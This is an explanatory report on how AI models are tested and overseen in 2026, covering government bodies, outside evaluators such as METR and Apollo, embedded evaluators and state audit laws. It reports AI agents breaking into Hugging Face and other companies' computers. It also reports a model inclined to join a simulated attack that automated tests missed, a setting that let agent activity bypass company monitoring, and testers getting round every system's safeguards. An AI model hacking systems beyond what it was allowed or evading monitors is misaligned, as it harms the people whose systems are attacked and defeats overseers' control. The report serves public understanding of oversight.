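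## AI: government testing bodies

CAISI, the US government's main office for testing AI models, has no power comparable to the FAA's authority to withhold a certificate from an airliner, and nobody has to act on CAISI's findings.

A developer has little need to press for a favourable verdict from a reviewer that can only advise the government. It would do better to lobby the government directly. The main risks to the reviewer are that the government might ignore its advice, forbid it to publish or appoint someone else. All three happened to CAISI in 2026.

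### Testing by agreement

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set up its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023.

OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards, so evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them.

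The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that these agreements are not contracts and that a company can withdraw at any time. CAISI cannot demand documents or delay a release. A company that found something dangerous in its own model could legally release it without submitting it. But a reviewer without power may also see more, because a company has less to fear from showing an unprotected model to people who cannot punish it.

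### A director, a web page and a halt to publishing

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he took the job. Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had given up valuable stock and moved across the country for the job, The Next Web reported. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

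Concern about someone who moves from a developer to the office that tests its products is reasonable. The usual remedy is for the newcomer to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer for a while. Burns had already given up stock. Dismissing him went much further and may deter other specialists, since many people qualified to run such an office have worked for a developer. Burns had hardly had time to evaluate anything, so his removal was probably not punishment for a finding. Chris Fall replaced him.

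In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, and the testing carried on.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack into computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it mentions NIST only as a channel through which other departments consult the Commerce Secretary.

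A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The newspaper cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026), an article on an investment website, attributes the pause to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and gives national security as the reason.

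That reason has some merit, because a detailed account of which model can break into which kind of system could help an attacker choose a tool. But CAISI could report that it had tested a model and found a serious problem without explaining how to exploit it. If it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are withholding a dangerous detail or an embarrassing result.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported giving the NSA a role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. Appeals to national competition usually work against reviewers, but Budd used one to support letting a reviewer publish. His argument is stronger for publishing the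 flaws of Chinese models than those of American ones, though, and the public needs to know about both.

### Who decided on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates this to 12 June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. A report, apparently from Amazon, of a way around the model's safeguards had prompted the decision, and the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for what was too dangerous to release.

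CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence. It described a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The company strengthened the models' security, and access resumed on 1 July.

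OpenAI had a similar experience. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. CAISI again had only a marginal part in the decision.

Political pressure on nuclear and aviation reviewers has mostly favoured approval. With AI models, the same administration stopped releases and then, within weeks, made them easier. Anthropic improved its security after it was blocked, which may mean the block was justified, but a company shut out of its market has reason to make any changes officials ask for, needed or not. The government's motives were harder to judge because of its quarrel with Anthropic. Without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot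 tell whether the withdrawal was a false rejection or the models' return 19 days later was a false acceptance.

These decisions could also make CAISI's work harder. Companies have been willing to show it unprotected models partly because it cannot punish them. They may share less if other officials can use its findings to take a product off the market.

### The framework nobody may read

Executive Order 14409 also called for a voluntary review framework within 60 days. A developer could ask the government whether a model was covered, and then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

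A White House official said on 3 August that the US government's voluntary AI safety tests were final. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) noted that the official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. On 4 August the administration went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that might take part would see the details.

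Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. That is a large gap, because a developer cannot recall an open model once other people have copies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia's staff took part in the meetings, and that its chief executive, who champions open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. This does not show that Nvidia secured the exclusion, because the administration had been promoting open models since 2025.

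Secrecy makes it hard to hold the reviewers to a standard. If the government clears a dangerous model, critics cannot show that the model failed a published test. If the government delays a safe model, the developer cannot easily show that a rival got better treatment. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry also feared that companies outside the briefing would stay away from the framework because they knew too little about it.

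Critics who usually disagree about regulation also doubted that the scheme was voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it was a "de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called it voluntary "in name only". A company deciding whether to decline a review would have to consider what had happened to Anthropic in June.

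Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the text of the White House framework for testing AI models, the list of participants and the legal basis on 7 August. It sued on 1 September and asked the court for a preliminary injunction, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group argues in *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records lose their value within weeks because new models are already going through the review. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not published the framework. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

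Meanwhile, the White House had begun a second scheme. In late September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October, the Associated Press reported that the country's intelligence chief would lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). At a meeting in December, the six companies promised the task force that they would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the officials Stan lists at the meeting came from CAISI.

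### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It also lacks the power to block a model, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. CAISI has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan, which puts the British figure at a little under $90 million.

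The institute's findings also reach the public. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings only in private. The institute also publishes its own research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 stated that its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested.

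The institute's influence comes partly from personal connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, became interim director in September 2025. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Advisers this close to the government are harder to ignore, but they may also find it awkward to publish something that embarrasses it.

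The institute has few formal protections. It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI investment and spreading its use through the economy. The IAEA's advisers warned against putting a nuclear regulator in that position. No statute guarantees the institute's existence or its right to publish, so ministers could silence it much as the White House silenced CAISI. The public might find out only through a leak, which is how Americans learned of the June instruction.

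The institute also depends on mostly American companies, which can refuse it access and which decide what goes into their own safety documents. A tester who wants to see the next model has some reason to word a finding tactfully. The vulnerabilities reported in those documents show that the institute does report problems, but not whether it has ever advised against a release, or what happened if it did.

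### The EU AI Office

The European Union has given its reviewer, the AI Office, far more power. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those that run chatbots. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €3 billion, about a thousand times what Boeing paid in January 2026 for hundreds of violations.

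The Act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. The company assesses the risks first, and the office then decides whether to intervene. If the office hesitates, the model stays on the market, much as a patent examiner who finds no reason to refuse must grant the patent. The office's authority is also limited to the European market. The Next Web reported that in the spring of 2026 the EU was asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos for its own cyber defence, while the White House opposed the company's plan to offer the model more widely.

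Companies have mainly pressed for changes to the rules, which affect every later case. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The proposal kept the AI Office's main duties on general-purpose models in place. The US government has also objected to European regulation of American technology companies, and Trump has threatened tariffs over it.

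The greater danger for the reviewer is that similar arguments will influence individual cases. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which makes the office's formal decisions and also runs the EU's trade and industrial policy. The office's own tasks include encouraging the development and use of AI. If its technical staff wanted to restrict an American model during a tariff dispute, the commissioners could decide the timing was wrong.

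The public would be more likely to learn why the Commission fined a company than why it dropped an investigation. A company can contest a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, where the Commission would have to defend its reasons. If the Commission dropped an investigation, no company would have reason to go to court, and the staff's advice might stay confidential. By December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show how it will use them.

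### Writing CAISI into law, or moving it

The most modest US proposal is to give CAISI a basis in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write the centre's existing work into law and authorise $20 million a year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

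A future administration would then need an act of Congress to abolish the office, and specialists might be more willing to join it. But a law that only lists CAISI's duties would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The White House could still have replaced the director, and senior officials could still have ignored the test results. A legal duty to publish a summary of every evaluation, with dangerous details removed, would have done more, because the White House could not have waived it with a private instruction.

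Some lawmakers also want to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department. The department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which may conflict with a finding that delays a valuable product. The House bill calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and lawmakers have discussed the Departments of Energy, War and State as alternatives.

Each department that CAISI could move to would bring its own conflict. The Energy Department has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, and it has shown at the NRC how a department that promotes a technology can influence that technology's regulator. The War Department wants to use the models it would be testing, and has fought with Anthropic over the terms. The State Department has less technical expertise and has to consider relations with other countries. A new commission outside the departments would avoid these conflicts, but after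 *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect the commissioners from dismissal if they had power to block models. A move might help CAISI win arguments inside the government, but the president would still have power over it in any department.

Funding for testing bodies also matters. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers it the best federal framework proposed by then, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a compulsory CAISI review would be only as strong as the centre's capacity to do it. An understaffed reviewer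 with a veto would have to delay every release or approve some models without adequate review.

### The bills of December 2026

By early December, Congress had three more ambitious proposals before it, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

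| Proposal | Who would test the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Commerce Secretary could block a model judged unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | No advanced model could come out without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

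The SAFE AI Act would strengthen CAISI the most. It would let the centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans in charge of AI research. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before public release. The Institute for Security and Technology offers some support for government testing, since there are only about five leading developers and a public body might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But even evaluators who were independent of the companies would not be independent of the president, whose officials would employ them.

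The SAFE AI Act would give the final decision to block a model to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. An official whom the president can dismiss also imposed the export controls on Anthropic in June. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would put private testers between the developer and the government, but a regulator in the Commerce Department would still hold the power to block a model. None of these arrangements would stop a president from getting a particular model released or withheld.

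The public would be much more likely to hear about a refusal than about an improper approval. A company whose model the government blocks can complain to Congress, the courts and the press, if it is willing to risk further trouble. If the Secretary approves a model against the evaluators' advice, the company has no reason to complain, and the evaluators may have to keep the matter confidential. The NRC can reject the nuclear safeguards committee's advice but has to do so in public. An AI law could likewise require the Secretary to publish the evaluators' recommendation and the reasons for departing from it, with a classified annex for details that would help an attacker.

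The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. If it became law in January 2027, the full system of standards and tests might not start until July 2028. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model on much the same basis as in June 2026, with no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

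## AI: outside evaluators and company safety staff

Until such a bill takes effect, American developers will mostly control outside review. A developer usually decides whether outsiders may examine a model before release, what they may see, how long they have and often what they may publish. Brundage and colleagues explain that when a review involves confidential information, the two sides negotiate a separate contract, and the public rarely sees its terms.

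METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, is unusual in publishing many of the terms it works under. Its early contracts gave it few rights. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an online post about its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, explains that METR could not share its findings outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would affect release decisions, and METR asked readers not to call the work an audit.

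### What METR's agreements allow

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can withstand a dispute with a developer better than an evaluator that depends on the developer's fees.

It does accept free use of the developers' models, and one investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a donor's grant as under the evaluator's control, but free credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. The paper also cites the argument that researchers who depend on a company's systems feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead the company to cut off their access, even if nobody censors them.

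In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sets out the terms. No company could veto the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

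Each company decided which of its confidential facts could appear. METR mentioned a deletion only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without any announcement at any point before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

An industry can look safer than it is when companies quietly withdraw from evaluation. Suppose an evaluator examines ten companies and finds serious problems at four. If two of those four withdraw, the public sees problems at two of eight companies, or 25% instead of 40%.

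METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason and was slow to contest deletions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and few reviewers in any industry are this candid. The companies were not paying METR, but its wish to be invited back was enough to influence its choices.

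OpenAI kept tighter control over the outside review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's systems, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The outsiders could therefore study what the agents did, but not how well OpenAI responded.

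OpenAI could also delete any confidential information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public one. METR adjusted some of the emphasis and tone after hearing from the company. It wrote that it was conscious while drafting that its report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that on the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page account, which METR had not seen.

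OpenAI was also generous in some respects. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, and it supplied a fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps. A company determined to hide something would probably not have invited them back.

In a published review from May 2026, METR (2026) found that the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic kept working with METR after this criticism. METR reviewed two sections of the next risk report that autumn, and in October Anthropic gave it much deeper access.

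This case involves one evaluator with secure funding and one company that wanted to be seen inviting criticism. The public also had to take some of the evidence on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished material and that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### How long evaluators get

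In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Kalkar and colleagues write that until recently outside testers often received a finished model shortly before its release, and they describe some of the time limits as "razor-thin". They cite an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had slashed its safety testing time, and they expect time to remain short under the arrangements that developers announced in September 2026. The leading companies now release a model about every two months on average, so even a three-week review takes up much of the time between releases.

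Suppose a tester has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw on each day of work. The chance of finding it is 27% after three days and 89% after 21 days. A report that the tester found nothing is therefore much weaker evidence that the flaw is absent after three days than after 21, although the wording may be the same.

Outside evaluators are also in a weaker position than the FDA because an American developer can usually release a model before they finish testing it, while a drug stays off the market if the FDA has not finished its review. A developer that gives evaluators too little time loses only the reassurance that a longer review would have given, and few customers will ask how long the evaluators had.

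Apollo Research adds that more time with the finished model would not be enough. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so no test just before release could have prevented the attack. Apollo stood to gain from this argument, since its business is evaluating models and it was then preparing to work inside developers, but the argument is sound for the Hugging Face attack.

### The case for working inside the company

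An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, usually in its offices, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for the idea. It argues that some of the greatest dangers depend on how a developer uses AI internally, what its agents are allowed to access and whether its monitors would detect misbehaviour. An outsider who can only send questions to a model cannot observe any of these things.

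In March 2026, one METR employee visited Anthropic for three weeks and discovered that changing one setting could make an agent's activity bypass much of the company's monitoring. METR thought that someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to notice this.

Evaluators on site can compare the company's official account with what they observe, and ask for more information when something looks wrong. Employees may tell them about concerns that the employees have not raised with management. Companies benefit too, because they can show evaluators confidential material on a company laptop in a supervised room instead of sending it over the internet.

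Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would control the text. Companies could remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would disclose whether a deletion mattered to their conclusions. If managers ignored a serious problem, the evaluators could take it to the board or a similar body.

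The paper acknowledges that long stays at a developer threaten evaluators' independence. It suggests rotating evaluators, making them wait before they take a job with a developer, and having colleagues who work elsewhere check their findings. It concedes that there may be too few qualified people to rotate.

Charnock and colleagues also raise another drawback of voluntary openness. A company that lets evaluators in risks embarrassment, and a court might order the evaluators to hand over what they learned. A rival that refuses them access avoids both risks. Careful companies may therefore share less, so embedding evaluators should be compulsory if it proves useful.

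### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access of this kind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Under Amodei's proposal the company could remove commercially sensitive information, legally privileged information, information useful to attackers and other parties' confidential information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive information could cover a lot. News that a company's monitoring often fails might drive away customers, so the company could sincerely consider the details commercially sensitive as well as unfavourable.

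A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Radar Digital's summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said its cuts were meant to protect confidential information.

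Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors.

A company with the power to approve a report can soften it without readers knowing, though asking for that power does not prove that anyone suppressed a finding. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a way to protect secrets without giving companies that power. The full report would go to the company and to the body that designates and oversees evaluators, which need not be part of the government. A shorter statement would go to the public. The company could dispute a finding before a separate panel, and the record would show any disagreement that remained. If the company withheld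 evidence, the evaluator could give a verdict of "insufficient evidence" instead of a pass.

Anthropic also hired Accenture, a large consulting firm, to embed evaluators, which raised a separate problem of funding. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in the same announcement, the company said pooled or government funding would be better than paying for the evaluators itself. Accenture can easily afford to lose one client, but the evaluation practice it is building around this contract may find that harder.

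OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read blog on AI, praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he judged that the assessors' access fell short of what Altman had promised in September.

### The case that embedding brings dependence

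Kalkar and colleagues see embedding evaluators in developers' offices as an early sign of capture. Their first concern is that if developers decide which evaluators come in and what they look at, the field will become good at answering developers' questions but not other people's. They think this has already happened with catastrophic risk, which dominates current evaluations and most of the new laws. Hospitals and employers that use AI need to know how it performs in their own work, which an evaluator in a developer's office is badly placed to find out. Even a completely honest evaluator might never examine the problem that matters most to the public under such an arrangement.

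Kalkar and colleagues are also concerned about who the evaluators are. Few people are qualified, and many of them have worked for the developers or know people who do. They quote researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff. The two groups also tend to agree about which risks are serious, so both may overlook the same things. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, likewise reported widespread questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

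This resembles Kwak's account of cultural capture in banking, and neither secure funding nor control of the text would prevent it. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that might win contracts if companies could no longer pick their evaluators, so they have an interest too.

Nobody has measured whether AI evaluators become more lenient after they start working on site at the companies they evaluate. Examples from banking and nuclear power point both ways. A regulator's employee who worked on site at a bank told one of its executives, "I'm one of you." But Michael Peck, a resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, argued that its reactors should be shut down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

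Peck had a protection that embedded AI evaluators lack, because a plant's owner cannot remove the NRC's inspectors. A developer that voluntarily invited evaluators can decline to renew the invitation. Evaluators with deeper access therefore have more to lose by offending the company. This suggests that the company's power to end the arrangement threatens evaluators' independence more than working in its office does.

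The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Charnock and colleagues focus mainly on what evaluators can see, and Kalkar and colleagues on who chooses and pays them. A common pool could assign evaluators to work inside a company that had no power to select or remove them. The remaining danger would be that evaluators grow too friendly with the company, which rotation could reduce as more people become qualified.

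### Safety staff and the launch date

A developer's own safety staff usually know more about a new model than outside evaluators do. Like Boeing's delegated reviewers, they examine their employer's product, but without a regulator's authority. If a problem turns up a week before launch, they have to persuade managers to delay a release that customers, investors and colleagues expect. Many also own shares in the company, a financial stake that Anthropic does not want its outside evaluators to have.

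Some companies make a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for safety decisions. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a person may have reasons to play down a difficult finding, or may lack the authority to act on it when doing so would be expensive. Employees may also be guarded with outside evaluators, or move awkward conversations to places where the evaluators cannot see them.

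Internal checks also miss problems. Anthropic reviews the simulated tasks on which it trains models, looking for any that might teach a model to seek power. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company has not measured how well its checks work, and the checks before training missed some faulty tasks. Its automated tests also failed to detect severe misalignment in a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A safety employee who doubts a model but has only clean test results has little evidence to support delaying its launch.

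An accident can give safety staff more influence. OpenAI acknowledged that the real attack on Hugging Face led it to slow model development temporarily, at great cost and with delays to its research. But this is weak evidence of the power of safety staff, who need to win the argument before anything goes wrong. A better test would be a case in which the staff objected, the chief executive wanted to go ahead, and the company published both positions.

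### Independence rules in standards and state laws

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard tries to define the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need four things:

- At a minimum they must be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally they should see its inner workings.
- They need enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests.
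- They need enough time to be thorough.
- They must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

By this measure, the investigation at OpenAI had ample computing power but fell short elsewhere, because the investigators could not question the model involved and OpenAI set the scope and could cut the text. A published standard makes such gaps easier to spot. According to METR's *Careers* page, METR contributed to AEF-1, so evaluators helped write the rules for their own profession. Evaluators know best what a test requires. However, a developer that dislikes the standard can look for an evaluator willing to work without it.

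The forum has also endorsed embedding evaluators, provided they keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant business ties with the developer and any payment that depends on the result. Charnock and colleagues adopt these conditions.

Some American states have begun to write similar ideas into law, and Illinois has gone furthest. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and "financially independent" of the developer.

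The developer still chooses the auditor, and normally pays it, since the law requires the developer to "annually retain a third party". Financial independence therefore has to mean something narrower than taking no money from the developer, such as owning no shares in it or selling it no other services. Gujarat's factories also hired their own auditors for a compulsory yearly check, with poor results until the researchers changed the system.

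The Illinois audit examines whether the developer has complied with the law, which requires it, among other things, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model. The clause requires developers to have an audit but does not require them to pass it, though an unfavourable audit would be evidence of a breach.

California's SB 813 lets the state designate evaluators, who must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use them, so a developer that expects an unfavorable evaluation can avoid it. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The public will be able to see who the auditors are, but developers will still be able to choose among them.

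Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, leaves less of the choice to companies. The state may approve up to five organisations for a pilot scheme, and it sets the standards they apply. Participation is voluntary, and a company that passes can use the result to support its defence in a civil lawsuit. This should attract companies, but it also gives them a reason to prefer the most lenient organisation, if the scheme lets them choose.

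No AI oversight regime has a long enough record to judge yet. METR conducted its first assessment inside a developer in March 2026, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, and Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028.
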